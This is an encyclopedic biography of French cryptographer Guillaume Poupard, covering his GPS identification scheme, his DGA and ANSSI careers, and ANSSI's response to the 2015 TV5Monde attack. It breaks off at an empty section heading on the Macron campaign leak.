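# Guillaume Poupard: a career from cryptography to ANSSI, Docaposte and Orange

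## Who is Guillaume Poupard, and how did he rise as an engineer of the French state?

Guillaume Poupard is a French cryptographer and armament engineer who has been Chief Trust Officer of the telecoms group Orange since 1 February 2026. From March 2014 to December 2022 he headed France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI (Agence nationale de la sécurité des systèmes d'information). He then spent three years as deputy chief executive of Docaposte, the digital subsidiary of the postal group La Poste. Orange hired him to define its strategy on trust and digital sovereignty (Orange, 2025). Digital sovereignty is the ability of a state or organisation to control the technology and data it depends on, including which foreign laws can apply to them. Poupard reports to Orange's chief executive, Christel Heydemann.

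According to his official biographies, Poupard held only state posts before 2023. The earlier dates in the table come from a short biography that ANSSI (2014) published when the government appointed him, and from Singapore International Cyber Week's *Guillaume Poupard*, a speaker's page from his years at the agency. Docaposte (2022) announced his move to the private sector, and ANSSI (2023) gave the month of his departure when it introduced his successor, Vincent Strubel.

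| Date | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Enters École polytechnique | ANSSI |
| 2000 | Doctorate in cryptography, École normale supérieure, Paris | Singapore International Cyber Week |
| Until 2006 | Expert, then head of the cryptography laboratory at the DCSSI, the state's directorate for information systems security | ANSSI |
| 2006 (2005 according to Docaposte) | Joins the Defence Ministry | ANSSI, Docaposte |
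| November 2010 | Head of information systems security in the technical directorate of the DGA, the ministry's procurement agency | ANSSI |
| 31 March 2014 | Takes office as director general of ANSSI | ANSSI |
| December 2022 | Leaves ANSSI | ANSSI |
| 1 January 2023 | Deputy chief executive of Docaposte | Docaposte |
| 1 February 2026 | Chief Trust Officer of Orange | Orange |

### The school and the corps

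École polytechnique is a state engineering school, founded in 1794, that comes under the Defence Ministry and selects its students by competitive examination. The French call it "X" and identify its alumni by that letter and their year of entry, so Poupard, who entered in 1992, is an X92. Some graduates of each class join one of the corps of engineers from which the state fills its senior technical posts. Poupard belongs to the corps of armament engineers, who are military officers that design, buy and test equipment. Many of them work at the Direction générale de l'armement (DGA).

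He came to the corps through research. According to Singapore International Cyber Week, he earned a research degree in armament engineering, followed by a doctorate under the cryptographer Jacques Stern and a university diploma in psychology. English versions of his biography tend to be unclear about the military side of his career. Orange's English announcement credited him with "a degree in weapons engineering", while the French text gives his rank, *ingénieur général de l'armement*.

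Poupard's rise through the ranks is only partly documented. He was an *ingénieur en chef*, roughly a colonel, when he took over ANSSI in 2014. Within the next four years he became an *ingénieur général* of the second class, the lowest general officer grade. The Ministère des Armées' *Mesures diverses d'ordre individuel* (2018), a list of senior promotions dated 12 December 2018, records his promotion to the first class from 1 January 2019, together with three other DGA engineers. This grade corresponds to *général de division* in the army. He had been running a civilian agency for nearly five years by then, but the armed forces minister still proposed his promotion because an armament engineer keeps his place in the corps when he works elsewhere in the state. The biographies from ANSSI, Docaposte and Orange mention no state decoration, but they are only a few lines long, so the omission is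 weak evidence that he has none.

### From the cryptography laboratory to the Defence Ministry

Poupard's first employer was the DCSSI (Direction centrale de la sécurité des systèmes d'information), where he joined the laboratory as a young cryptographer with a doctorate. The AASSDN, an association of former members of France's defence intelligence services, describes the directorate as the body in charge of national cybersecurity policy. It was part of the general secretariat for national defence, now the general secretariat for defence and national security (SGDSN), which coordinates security policy for the Prime Minister. Cryptography was the institution's oldest activity and close to the core of its work. Bruno Fuchs, who chaired the hearing recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 56* (2025), traced the institution back to a technical directorate for ciphers created in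 Algiers in 1943.

None of the biographies gives the year he started. The DCSSI replaced an earlier service on 31 July 2001, so he can have worked there under that name for about five years at most.

ANSSI says Poupard left the DCSSI for the Defence Ministry in 2006, while Docaposte says 2005. ANSSI's date deserves more trust because the agency is the DCSSI's direct successor and published the date eight years after the event, against seventeen for Docaposte. Docaposte also leaves out his time as an expert and has him starting as head of the laboratory. The Singapore page agrees with ANSSI, but Poupard was then ANSSI's director, so the text probably came from the agency and should not count as independent confirmation. The date matters little except for establishing how long, if at all, Poupard served under Patrick Pailloux, who took charge of the DCSSI on 7 October 2005 and whom he replaced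 in 2014.

For 2006 to 2010, the official accounts mention only "various functions" in government cryptography and cyberdefence, without naming any post. Government cryptography means the ciphers and devices that protect the state's secrets, and its results stay classified. The Singapore page adds that Poupard gradually moved from cryptography towards cybersecurity as a whole.

### Who does what: ANSSI, the armed forces and the DGA

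On 7 July 2009, while Poupard was at the ministry, the government turned his old directorate, the DCSSI, into ANSSI. A 2008 white paper on defence had identified a major attack on information systems as a strategic threat. According to an official answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the change was meant to give France a real capacity to defend its systems, with an operations centre to watch the administration's most sensitive networks around the clock.

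Pailloux, ANSSI's first head, explained the agency's work at a joint hearing of both houses in February 2013, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 58* (2013). To prevent attacks, ANSSI issues security rules, certifies products and tests whether attackers could break into important networks. It also responds to attacks, which Pailloux compared to the work of a fire brigade. He said prevention would take up 90% of the agency's time in a stable world, but the volume of attacks had pushed it aside. Rear Admiral Arnaud Coustillière, who was in charge of cyberdefence for the armed forces, recalled in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 79* (2013) that after an attack on the finance ministry, ANSSI first sent a handful of specialists to diagnose the damage and then some thirty engineers to plan the recovery. About 300 administrators worked on rebuilding the network.

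ANSSI's authority covers the ministries and the operators of vital importance, public or private bodies that French law designates as essential to the nation. The Defence Ministry, however, looks after its own security. It has far more to protect, including weapons, and it has to keep working when other ministries cannot. Inside the ministry, Coustillière's staff defended the networks day to day, and the DGA supplied the engineering. Coustillière named Poupard as his link to the technical teams.

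Civil and military work overlapped in practice. The DGA developed cryptographic equipment with industry, and ANSSI then approved it for classified information. ANSSI also built intrusion-detection probes that the Defence Ministry and others used. By 2013 the armed forces' analysis centre for computer defence and ANSSI had moved into the same premises.

### The DGA's security division, 2010–2014

In November 2010 Poupard took over the DGA division at the centre of this arrangement. It was responsible for the ministry's technical expertise in cybersecurity and for its technical policy, which covered what to build, what to buy and which suppliers to trust. Most of its staff worked at the DGA's Maîtrise de l'information centre in Bruz, near Rennes in Brittany.

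The best account of the job is Poupard's own testimony to the defence committee of the lower house on 10 July 2013, which fills the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 85* (2013). Parliament was preparing a military programming law, which sets defence spending for several years, and cyberdefence was one of its themes. OPECST's programme, *Le risque numérique* (2013), lists another engineer, Jean-François Ripoche, as the DGA's speaker at the joint hearing in February. Theatrum Belli's *Colloque au Sénat sur la cyberdéfense après le Livre blanc* (2013) lists Poupard, misspelt "Poupart", among the speakers at a Senate conference in May. At the July hearing he appeared alone, after Coustillière in June and six days before Pailloux, as the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 86* (2013) confirms.

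Poupard said no country of France's size could make every component of a modern system, and he did not want to try. For each planned system, his architects decided which parts could come off the shelf, from France or abroad, including open-source software that the DGA would modify. Other parts had to come from trusted French firms. The state made the small remainder itself. This included cryptographic algorithms, because the whole system can collapse if they fail. France no longer manufactured microprocessors, he said, but it did produce security chips, and the DGA put its own algorithms into chips whose design and production it supervised.

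Poupard told the deputies that a system can be safer than its weakest component, contrary to common belief. He said a good architecture can protect what matters even if it contains parts nobody fully controls, provided the engineers know which parts those are. To find out, they sometimes had to reverse-engineer software. French intellectual property law allowed this for interoperability but not for security, so he asked for a change that would give the state that right.

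About fifty of his staff were architects who worked directly with the DGA's weapons programmes, which was the newer part of the job. He worried little about older weapons, which a cyberattack could hardly reach. Newer ones were connected to one another and full of civilian components, and Coustillière had told the same committee that a single FREMM frigate contained 2,400 information systems. Warships also use industrial controllers, the small computers that run pumps and motors in factories, and Stuxnet, the attack on Iran's uranium enrichment plants, had shown what an intruder could do with them. Ordinary cybercrime was outside his remit. When a deputy asked about offensive weapons, he replied that the subject was classified, then acknowledged that his division's research served attack as well as defence.

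The division was growing fast:

| | Late 2010 or 2011 | Mid-2013 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 160 | 260 | over 400 in 2017 |
| Research contracts with industry and laboratories, per year | €10 million | €22–23 million | €30 million "in the short term" |

Later in the hearing he spoke as if the €30 million had already arrived, so the tripling he claimed partly depended on money still to come. A separate scheme for small firms was worth about €3 million a year. He described the constraint as people rather than money. He said he could hire excellent engineers for less than American salaries because the problems were interesting and existed nowhere else, but he could train only so many at once. Doctoral students whom the services could also clear for secret work were even scarcer.

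The cyber teams at Bruz grew from 250 people in 2014 to more than 500 in 2021, according to the DGA (2021). This growth is in the direction Poupard forecast, but it does not show whether his forecast was met. The DGA figures cover only Bruz, while Poupard counted a division that was mostly but not entirely based there, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

Poupard was addressing a committee that would help set his budget, and he chose to reassure it. He said France could build cryptographic algorithms whose strength rested on mathematical proof. He made no such claim about computer attacks in general, where there is no scale of measurement and people defend against the threats they know. Even so, one deputy, Jean-Michel Villaumé, remarked on how reassuring he sounded. Captain Alexis Latty of the armed forces staff had been blunter in February, when he said that the ministry's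 security still fell short of the threat after ten years of effort. The two statements are compatible, because Poupard was most confident about the networks and ciphers his engineers had designed for secrecy, while Latty was speaking of everything the ministry ran.

He also said that afternoon that it was essential to require companies to report attacks, because the state could not otherwise learn what it faced. He wanted small firms, which could not be expected to employ security specialists, to have secure cloud services, where an outside provider runs a customer's computing. He said foreign services were very effective but did not deserve the same trust as French or European ones, which had to exist. He argued that allies would dare to share their secrets with a country that could protect its own unaided, so sovereignty did not mean withdrawal. He thought many European states had already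 given up and wanted others to protect them.

Eight months later, on 26 March 2014, the Council of Ministers appointed him head of ANSSI. He started on Monday 31 March, aged 41. (The Singapore page gives 27 March for the appointment, perhaps the date of the formal decree.) ANSSI had succeeded the directorate where he had once run a laboratory, and it had been approving his division's products for more than three years. He would also lead more people than before. Senator Jean-Marie Bockel had told the February hearing that ANSSI should reach 500 staff by 2015.

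## What did he contribute to cryptography?

Poupard's main contribution to published cryptography is the security analysis of the GPS scheme, a method that lets a very cheap chip prove its identity. GPS stands for Girault, Poupard and Stern. Marc Girault proposed the method in 1991, and Poupard and his thesis supervisor, Jacques Stern, worked out how secure it was and under what conditions.

Poupard did this work as a doctoral student at the École normale supérieure. École polytechnique awarded the degree in 2000, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a database of doctorates. His thesis was *Authentification d'entités, de messages et de clés cryptographiques : théorie et pratique* ("Authentication of entities, messages and cryptographic keys: theory and practice"). Authenticating an entity means checking that a person or device is what it claims to be, while authenticating a message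 means checking who sent it and that nobody has altered it.

### Keys, logarithms and zero-knowledge proofs

In the oldest kind of cryptography, both sides share a secret. A motorway toll that checked drivers' cards this way would need a master secret in its equipment, and a thief who extracted that secret could forge cards. Public-key cryptography avoids this by giving each user two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that the user keeps secret and a public key that anyone may know. Nobody should be able to work out the private key from the public one in a reasonable time.

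GPS computes the public key I from the secret number s by raising a base g to the power s, dividing by a large fixed number n and keeping only the remainder (I = g^s mod n). A computer does this quickly even when s is about 48 digits long. Recovering s from I is the discrete logarithm problem, which has no known efficient solution on ordinary computers when n is large and well chosen.

A card could prove that it holds the secret s by revealing it, but anyone who saw s could then impersonate the card. A zero-knowledge proof, an idea from 1985, lets the card prove that it holds s without giving the verifier anything the verifier could not have produced alone.

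### The scheme step by step

The table shows the steps of one identification, with the general rule on the left and a toy example on the right. The example uses g = 2 and n = 1081, so every power is given as its remainder after division by 1081.

| Step | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | The card holds s; everyone knows I = g^s | s = 13, I = 625 |
| Commitment | The card picks a random r and sends x = g^r | r = 100, x = 209 |
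| Challenge | The verifier sends a random c | c = 5 |
| Answer | The card sends y = r + cs | y = 100 + 5 × 13 = 165 |
| Check | The verifier tests whether g^y = x·I^c | Both sides equal 392 |

The check works because g^(r + cs) equals g^r multiplied by (g^s)^c. The verifier needs only x, c, y and the public key, and never sees r or s.

The card has to commit to x before it receives the challenge c, because an impostor who knew c in advance could pick any y, compute x = g^y / I^c and pass the check without knowing s. An impostor can still guess c, but with 2^32 possible challenges he succeeds about once in four billion attempts.

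Anyone can use the same trick to write a convincing record of an identification, by choosing c and y first and working backwards to x. So an eavesdropper who collects real records learns no more about s than he could from records he made up himself.

The card must never use the same r twice, because an eavesdropper could then work out the private key. If the card reuses r = 100 for a second challenge, c = 2, it answers y = 100 + 2 × 13 = 126. The eavesdropper subtracts this from the first answer and gets 165 − 126 = 39. The challenges differ by 3, so the private key is s = 39/3 = 13.

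### Why the card works with whole numbers

GPS is a variation on a scheme that the German cryptographer Claus Schnorr published in 1989. The powers of g repeat after a certain number of steps, called the order of g. In Schnorr's scheme everyone knows the order, and the card divides r + cs by it and sends only the remainder. This keeps the answer short and hides s perfectly, since every remainder is equally likely. Girault changed the scheme by leaving out the division.

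The GPS scheme suits cheap smart cards because, once the challenge arrives, the card does only one multiplication and one addition on ordinary whole numbers. It does not need the special processor that other public-key methods require, which particularly helps contactless cards, since they draw their power from the reader's field. The card does not need the order of the base g either, so the modulus n can be the product of two primes that its maker then discards. Girault, Poupard and Stern (2006), in *On the Fly Authentication and Signature Schemes*, estimate that a GPS version of Schnorr's own setting halves the computation at the moment of identification.

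Omitting the division requires a longer r, because the size of y now reveals something about the size of cs. Suppose the card in the example drew r only from 0 to 9, and drew 5. Its answer to c = 5 would be 70. An eavesdropper would know that 5s lies between 61 and 70, so s must be 13 or 14. To prevent this, the card has to draw r from a range so much wider than the largest possible cs that adding cs makes no visible difference. The example's r = 100 is far too small for this and only illustrates the arithmetic.

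Girault and colleagues specify how much wider the range of r should be. If S is the number of possible secrets, B the number of possible challenges and A the number of possible values of r, they advise A = S × B × 2^80. They prove that the total difference in probability between real and invented exchanges is then less than 4SB/A per round, or 2^−78. The margin between r and cs grew from 40 bits (binary digits) in the sizes Girault suggested in 1991 to 60 in the card that Poupard and Stern tested for identification in 1998, and to 80 in the 2006 advice.

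The slow part, computing x = g^r, does not depend on the challenge, so the card or its issuer can do it beforehand. On a 450 MHz Pentium III, this step took 10.1 milliseconds, while computing the answer y took less than 0.001 milliseconds.

### Who deserves credit for what

The protocol first appeared in Girault (1991), *Self-certified public keys*, a paper mainly about public keys that need no separate certificate. Girault listed the protocol's security properties and wrote that they "can be proven", but he gave no proof. He worked in Caen for a research unit shared by La Poste and France Télécom, which later became Orange. Both groups later employed Poupard after he left government service.

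Seven years later, Poupard and Stern published *Security Analysis of a Practical "on the fly" Authentication and Signature Generation*, in which they wrote, "we have not invented a new scheme". They thought cryptographers had neglected Girault's protocol because nobody had analysed it, which might have made it seem dangerous. They proved the security of the identification protocol and a signature version, gave advice on parameters and ran a test on a real card. Cathalo, Koeune and Quisquater (2003), from the Belgian university UCL, likewise attributed the scheme to Girault and the security proof to Poupard and Stern.

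All three published the full treatment in a 2006 article, which the *Journal of Cryptology* had received in August 2002. The article defines the attacker more precisely, completes the proof and extends the scheme from remainders modulo n to other mathematical groups, including elliptic curves.

Girault came up with the idea that makes GPS fast. Poupard helped develop the argument that made the scheme reasonable to trust, and helped show that it ran on cheap hardware.

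### What the proofs establish

The 2006 article proves that a card knowing s always passes identification, and that its exchanges reveal essentially nothing about s, even to a dishonest verifier who chooses challenges to extract information. It also proves that anyone with a real chance of impersonating the card could compute discrete logarithms with short exponents, meaning secrets limited to a range such as 160 bits. Impersonation is therefore hard as long as computing those logarithms is hard.

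The third proof, the difficult one, begins with the subtraction that revealed s = 13. If an impostor can answer two different challenges after the same commitment, the difference σ between the answers and the difference τ between the challenges satisfy g^σ = I^τ. In Schnorr's scheme, dividing σ by τ using the known order of g then gives the secret. In GPS nobody knows the order, so the division may be impossible.

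Girault and colleagues get around this by considering two cases. If σ = sτ, dividing σ by τ gives the secret s. Otherwise, σ − sτ is a multiple of the unknown order. Someone who had created a test key, and so knew its s, could calculate that multiple and use it to find the secrets behind other public keys. In both cases, the impostor's method solves a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard.

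The result has conditions, some of which matter in practice:

- **Rounds.** The proof against a dishonest verifier requires the exchange to be repeated more often as the security level rises. Many real applications, and the authors' own card, use a single round.
- **Attacks outside the model.** The attacker may question the card first and try to impersonate it later. The proof does not cover one who runs several sessions with the card at once, resets it to an earlier state, or relays messages between a card and a reader in real time.
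- **Signatures.** To sign a document, the signer replaces the verifier's challenge with the output of a hash function, which condenses the document and the commitment into a short number. The proof treats this function as perfectly random. Girault and colleagues call this a good engineering principle, and they accept that it falls short of an absolute proof.

*On the Soundness of Girault's Scheme* (Boudot, 2000) identified another limit. The 1998 proof holds for identification and signatures, where the attacker cannot choose the public key, but other protocols use the same exchange in settings where he can. In those settings, an attacker who knows the secret behind −I, but not the one behind I, succeeds half the time, because the minus sign disappears whenever the challenge is even. Designers therefore could not assume that the exchange was secure for other uses.

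A mathematical proof of security also gives little assurance about the chip that does the calculations. Cathalo and colleagues showed that someone who learned the number of 1s in the binary form of several values of r could recover the private key. They also described a timing attack and proposed countermeasures.

### The test on a smart card

The intended application was a toll that a car could pass without stopping, which allowed about 100 milliseconds for everything. A GPS program written for a low-cost card with a 6805 chip took up about 300 bytes.

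| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Size of n | 1536 bits |
| Sizes of s, c and r | 160, 35 and 275 bits |
| Stored commitments in 4 KB of memory | 655 |
| Computation at 3.57 MHz | under 2 ms |
| Data exchanged | 45 bytes |
| Total time on a 9,600-baud link | about 40 ms |
| Total time on a 115,000-baud link | about 5 ms |

Sending data took nearly all the time, and even the slow link met the toll's limit. The article's summary gives the time as "less than 20 milliseconds", which matches neither total. The same figure appears in the summary of the 1998 paper, where it fits because that test took 18.3 milliseconds with a 768-bit n and a 19,200-baud link. The sentence was probably carried over from that paper.

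The card could hold 655 commitments because it stored only a 50-bit hash of each x and regenerated the matching r from a seed when needed. Each stored value, called a coupon, is good for one identification, so the card eventually runs out and needs new ones. Canard, Ferreira and Robshaw acknowledge in *Improved (and Practical) Public-key Authentication for UHF RFID Tags* that coupons do not suit every use.

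In 2006 Girault and colleagues considered a key size of 1536 bits adequate for the following years and suggested 2048 for more demanding uses of the version with a prime modulus. Official guidance now generally sets a minimum of 2048 bits, or about 3072 for long-term protection. A large quantum computer would break the scheme at any of these sizes.

### NESSIE, ISO and later use

NESSIE, a three-year research project under the European Commission, selected GPS in 2003. The project began in 2000 to recommend a new generation of cryptographic methods. Preneel (2002) reports in *NESSIE* that the project received 39 submissions, including seventeen block ciphers and seven signature schemes. GPS was the only identification scheme among them. The draft of the project's final book, NESSIE (2004), includes a chapter on GPS.

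NESSIE's choice of the scheme is better evidence that it was sound than that it was superior, since it had no rival in its category. The École normale supérieure, where Stern taught and Poupard had done his doctorate, was also one of the project's seven partners. However, NESSIE assigned each submission to two partners for separate assessments, invited outsiders to attack it, and discarded methods that failed.

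The international standards bodies ISO and IEC included GPS identification in the second edition of their standard 9798-5, published in December 2004. The edition now in force, ISO/IEC (2009), is due for revision. It states that its mechanisms are not strictly zero-knowledge for every choice of parameters, and the width of the range for r shows why the choice matters. Two GPS signature variants later entered another standard, ISO/IEC 14888-2.

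Researchers at Orange continued working on the scheme under the name cryptoGPS, which they wanted to use against counterfeiting in RFID tags, the small radio labels that manufacturers attach to goods. Canard and colleagues cite a chip on which all the cryptographic parts of cryptoGPS took up the area of about 2,800 simple logic gates, whereas elliptic-curve calculations on the tag itself would take more than 13,000. They also proposed a version with one fewer message. Orange's laboratories were working on the scheme, whose name includes Poupard's initial, well before the company hired him, but its announcement of his appointment doesn't mention it.

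### Other papers, and an attack on a GPS variant

CSAuthors, a bibliographic database, lists at least 23 papers by Poupard from 1997 to 2006. Nearly all the known ones have co-authors, and Stern's list in *Publications* shows how closely he and Poupard worked together.

Several of these papers are about sharing control of a secret key. In any system that collects encrypted ballots, whoever holds the decryption key can read individual votes. *Sharing Decryption in the Context of Voting or Lotteries* (2000), by Poupard, Stern and Pierre-Alain Fouque, addressed this problem by splitting the key among several people, who must cooperate to use it. The three wrote *Practical Multi-candidates Election System* (2001) with Olivier Baudron and David Pointcheval. Poupard later worked at Docaposte, which sells electronic voting. He and Stern also wrote about how two parties can generate a shared key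 for RSA, a widely used public-key system.

In 1998 he and seven others designed the Decorrelated Fast Cipher, a candidate in the American competition to choose a new encryption standard, the AES. Another cipher, Rijndael, won. Here too he was interested in cheap hardware, and one of the papers describes the Decorrelated Fast Cipher as well suited to low-cost smart cards.

From 2003, Poupard's papers were more often about attacking cryptographic systems. With Stern and Antoine Joux, he attacked standardised message authentication codes, the short tags that reveal whether someone has altered a message. Fouque, who spent two years in the DCSSI's cryptography laboratory after his thesis, worked with Poupard there on side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from a chip's physical behaviour, such as its power consumption. In his habilitation thesis, *Sur Quelques Méthodes Algébriques et Statistiques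 en Cryptanalyse* (2010), Fouque thanked Poupard and another colleague for the laboratory's "unforgettable" atmosphere.

One of the attacks concerned GPS itself. Some chips are too simple to multiply c by s easily. In 2004 Girault and Lefranc, in *Public Key Authentication with One (Online) Single Addition*, proposed several ways to reduce this work. One was to make s the product of two numbers with few 1s in their binary forms, because a chip can multiply by such numbers using only a few additions. In their example, this cut the work from 2,560 single-bit additions to 1,168. They believed that an attacker could do no better than try every possible pair of factors, which would take about 2^84 multiplications.

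*A New Baby-Step Giant-Step Algorithm and Some Applications to Cryptanalysis*, published by Coron, Lefranc and Poupard in 2005, proved Girault and Lefranc wrong about how much work an attack would take. In the baby-step giant-step method, a classic shortcut for discrete logarithms, the attacker computes two lists and looks for a value that occurs in both, which takes far less work than trying every secret. A version for secrets that are products already existed, but it required the order of g, which is secret in GPS. Coron, Lefranc and Poupard rearranged the calculation to avoid using the order, which reduced the work to 2^73. A second attack, which also exploited the small number of 1s, reduced it to 2^54, about a billion times less than Girault and Lefranc had counted on.

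The attack did not affect the basic scheme, where s is an ordinary random number. Coron and colleagues also suggested a repair, with more 1s in both factors, but it raised the work to 2,100 additions, which lost most of the saving. David Lefranc, who had helped design the variant, also helped break it. Coron and colleagues thank Girault, among others, for comments.

Poupard's listed publications stop in 2006, around the time he moved to the Defence Ministry and its classified cryptography.

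## What did he do as head of ANSSI from 2014 to 2022?

Poupard ran ANSSI for eight years and nine months, nearly twice as long as Patrick Pailloux, his only predecessor. In that time the agency grew from 350 people to just over 600, gained legal powers over the companies most essential to the country, and extended its help to hospitals and town halls. Attacks on the television channel TV5Monde in 2015 and on Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign in 2017 brought the agency to public attention.

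### What the director general decides

The Council of Ministers appoints the director general, who answers to the secretary general for defence and national security and ultimately to the Prime Minister. Parliament passes the laws and the budget, and the government signs the decrees that put the laws into effect. The director general runs the agency, sets its priorities within those limits and speaks for it in public.

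In *Papiers numériques* (2020), ANSSI's annual review, Poupard called the agency an "administrative UFO" because it could act on regulation, technology, operations and strategy together. He valued this breadth and the agency's place under the Prime Minister, which kept it close to the state's highest authorities.

Daviot (2022) saw a drawback in that arrangement. He argued that the founders of French cybersecurity had deliberately kept the economy and finance ministry at a distance so that ANSSI could get the staff and money it needed. In his view, the national cyberdefence strategy of February 2018 then weakened cooperation between ministries by splitting the work into four "operational chains". He added that by 2022 these chains existed only in a few PowerPoint slides. The strategy came from the secretariat above ANSSI rather than from Poupard.

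### Staff and money

The February 2014 figures in the table come from ANSSI (2014). The agency missed its target of 500 staff for 2015 and ended that year with about 460, according to its *Rapport d'activité 2015* (2016). The later figures come from the 2020 review, ANSSI's *Rapport d'activité 2022* (2023) and its 2023 review.

| Date | Staff | Budget excluding payroll |
|---|---|---|
| February 2014 | 350 | €50 million |
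| End of 2015 | about 460 | – |
| End of 2019 | 610 | – |
| 2022 | just over 600 (estimate) | €22.8 million |
| 2023, under his successor | 634 | €29.8 million |

The estimate for 2022 is the 573 staff of 2021 plus the 40 posts created that year. Staff numbers had dipped because in July 2020 the secretariat moved ANSSI's digital branch, which built secure communications for the government, into a new operator called OSIIC. The branch's work had included an intranet for classified exchanges, with 1,350 terminals by 2015, and a hardened version of Android that 1,200 gendarmes tested on their phones and tablets.

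The transfer probably also explains part of the fall in the budget. In 2014 ANSSI had €80 million, of which €30 million went on salaries. That left €50 million, more than twice what it had in 2022. But by then the agency no longer did all the same work, so the figures don't show that the state halved its effort.

ANSSI found it as hard to keep staff as to recruit them. In 2015, three-quarters of its staff were on contracts, mostly fixed-term, because the civil service had few of the specialists the agency needed. Companies were keen to hire anyone ANSSI had trained. Poupard acknowledged the high turnover but regarded it as mainly a good thing, since those who left took the agency's habits with them.

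By 2019 Poupard was saying that ANSSI could not just keep growing and had to do more with each euro and post. At its tenth-anniversary festival that June, he announced three priorities: training, the use of data, and developing solutions with outside partners. In November 2022, the Senate's foreign affairs and defence committee still concluded that threats were growing faster than resources (Sénat, 2022). The government's 2023 budget gave the secretariat 95 more posts, nearly half of them for ANSSI, according to a report to the Assemblée nationale.

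### Security duties, in France and then in Europe

Poupard had told deputies in July 2013 that companies should have to report attacks. Parliament imposed that duty on operators of vital importance in the military programming law of 18 December 2013, three months before he took over ANSSI. The law also required them to use services that detect intrusions. As head of ANSSI, Poupard was responsible for putting the law into practice.

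In October 2014, ANSSI brought ministries and operators together in working groups, one for each sector, to write rules that a power company or a bank could follow. On 29 March 2015, the government published three decrees covering the operators' obligations, the approval of security firms, and a power for ANSSI to make telecoms companies identify the victims of an attack. Detailed orders for each sector were to follow in 2016.

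This was slow, but it fitted the approach Poupard had announced at the 2014 Assises, the annual meeting of security professionals in Monaco. His slogan was "Oser dire oui !" ("Dare to say yes!"). ANSSI (2014) presented the speech as a continuation of his predecessor's work, with an emphasis on acting "collectively" with public and private bodies.

The European Union was negotiating similar duties at the same time. The Commission had started the process in 2013, and in December 2015 the European Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement on the Network and Information Security (NIS) directive. It created a category of operators of essential services, similar to France's operators of vital importance. These operators had to take suitable security measures and report serious incidents to the authorities. ANSSI had taken part in the negotiations for three years and called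 the result a success for the French view of cybersecurity. The resemblance between the French and European rules supports that claim, although the agency was judging its own work.

A second directive, NIS 2, came at the end of his term. France steered the negotiations while it held the presidency of the Council of the EU in the first half of 2022, and the European Parliament voted for the text in November. ANSSI expected the directive to increase the number of regulated bodies more than tenfold, and Poupard's successor would be responsible for applying it.

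### Approved suppliers and SecNumCloud

ANSSI could not inspect or rescue everyone itself, so it increasingly relied on private firms that it had checked. It has two levels of approval. Certification means that a laboratory has tested a product's security functions, but only qualification, which takes longer, amounts to a recommendation. ANSSI qualified 13 products in 2015 and issued 155 qualifications in 2022. These figures aren't strictly comparable, but they give an idea of how much this activity had grown.

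In 2015 the agency also used its own money to buy a general licence for encryption and other security software from the company Prim'X, so that any state service could use the software and pay only for support. It had never done this before.

SecNumCloud applies the same method to cloud services. ANSSI introduced it in 2016, three years after Poupard called for secure French or European cloud services. Version 3.2, from 2022, spelled out criteria for protection against laws from outside Europe. Under such laws, even a provider with excellent security against hacking may still have to hand over a customer's data if a foreign government orders it to.

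The agency wrote the requirements for this qualification itself, whereas Parliament imposed the duties on vital operators. But providers apply voluntarily, so the qualification's effect depends on whether customers insist on it.

### Hospitals, local authorities and the Campus Cyber

In 2015 ANSSI's incident teams worked mainly for ministries and operators of vital importance. They were also starting to see ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. That December the agency posted its first four regional representatives to reach town halls and small companies. The agency and the interior ministry were also planning a national platform to direct victims to local help.

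Seven years later, ransomware had become a routine danger for these bodies. After a quiet first half of 2022, attacks multiplied from the summer, especially against local authorities and health institutions. ANSSI recorded 831 confirmed incidents that year, though espionage still took up more of its effort than any other threat.

ANSSI's main response was a programme of "cybersecurity pathways" to help hospitals, local authorities and other public bodies start securing their systems. France Relance, the government's recovery plan after the Covid pandemic, funded the programme. In 2022 it supported 950 beneficiaries, 715 of them local authorities. ANSSI also helped set up 12 regional incident-response teams so that small towns could call for help closer than Paris. In his editorial for ANSSI's *Rapport d'activité 2021* (2022), Poupard credited the Prime Minister with prompting a parallel plan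 to secure the ministries, and the agency with deploying the pathways.

These numbers count bodies that received help. They do not show how many became harder to attack.

The Campus Cyber, a shared site in the Paris area for companies, researchers and public services, opened on 15 February 2022. ANSSI moved its training centre and some of its staff there in June. In December, ANSSI, the Campus and a business-continuity association ran a crisis exercise for nearly a hundred organisations. The exercise was meant to involve people from outside cybersecurity, and they made up about 70% of the participants. The engineering school EPITA (2023) reported that Poupard's last speech to the Assises, in 2022, was about this change of scale.

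### The attack on TV5Monde

At about 9 p.m. on 8 April 2015, the Twitter and Facebook accounts of TV5Monde, an international French-language broadcaster, began to show Islamic State propaganda under the name "Cybercaliphate". Minutes later the attackers defaced the website and the channel went off the air. They also disabled its email and erased firmware, the built-in code that equipment needs to run. The channel's technicians unplugged everything to limit the damage.

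TV5Monde called ANSSI within minutes. The channel was not an operator of vital importance, but the agency still sent up to twenty people in the first days. Some mapped the network so that the team would know what it had to defend, while others investigated and preserved evidence. They then took back control and strengthened security to keep the attackers from returning.

Broadcasting recovered faster than the network. A single programme went out on all channels at 5 a.m. on 9 April, each channel had its own schedule again by about 10 a.m., and the live evening news ran normally at 6 p.m. ANSSI stayed until the end of July, when private contractors took over.

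The investigators found that the intruders had been inside TV5Monde's systems for several weeks. The station had put availability ahead of security, and on 27 April its managers admitted to other broadcasters that they had not foreseen the threat. Yves Bigot, the director general, later said the station had been a couple of hours from disappearing for good.

Poupard called the attack the first publicly visible attempt to destroy a French organisation by computer. He said ANSSI had already worked through the general scenario, which helped it restore the situation quickly. About twenty major attacks hit France that year, and this was the only one he would name.

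The attackers had falsely presented themselves as Islamic State. In 2015, the American security firm FireEye linked the attack to APT28, a hacking group also known as Fancy Bear that Western researchers associate with the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Poupard told the Associated Press in June 2017 that the attackers had used very specific destructive tools and that the operation closely resembled APT28's work. France did not officially accuse anyone of the attack while he was in office.

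### The leak from the Macron campaign

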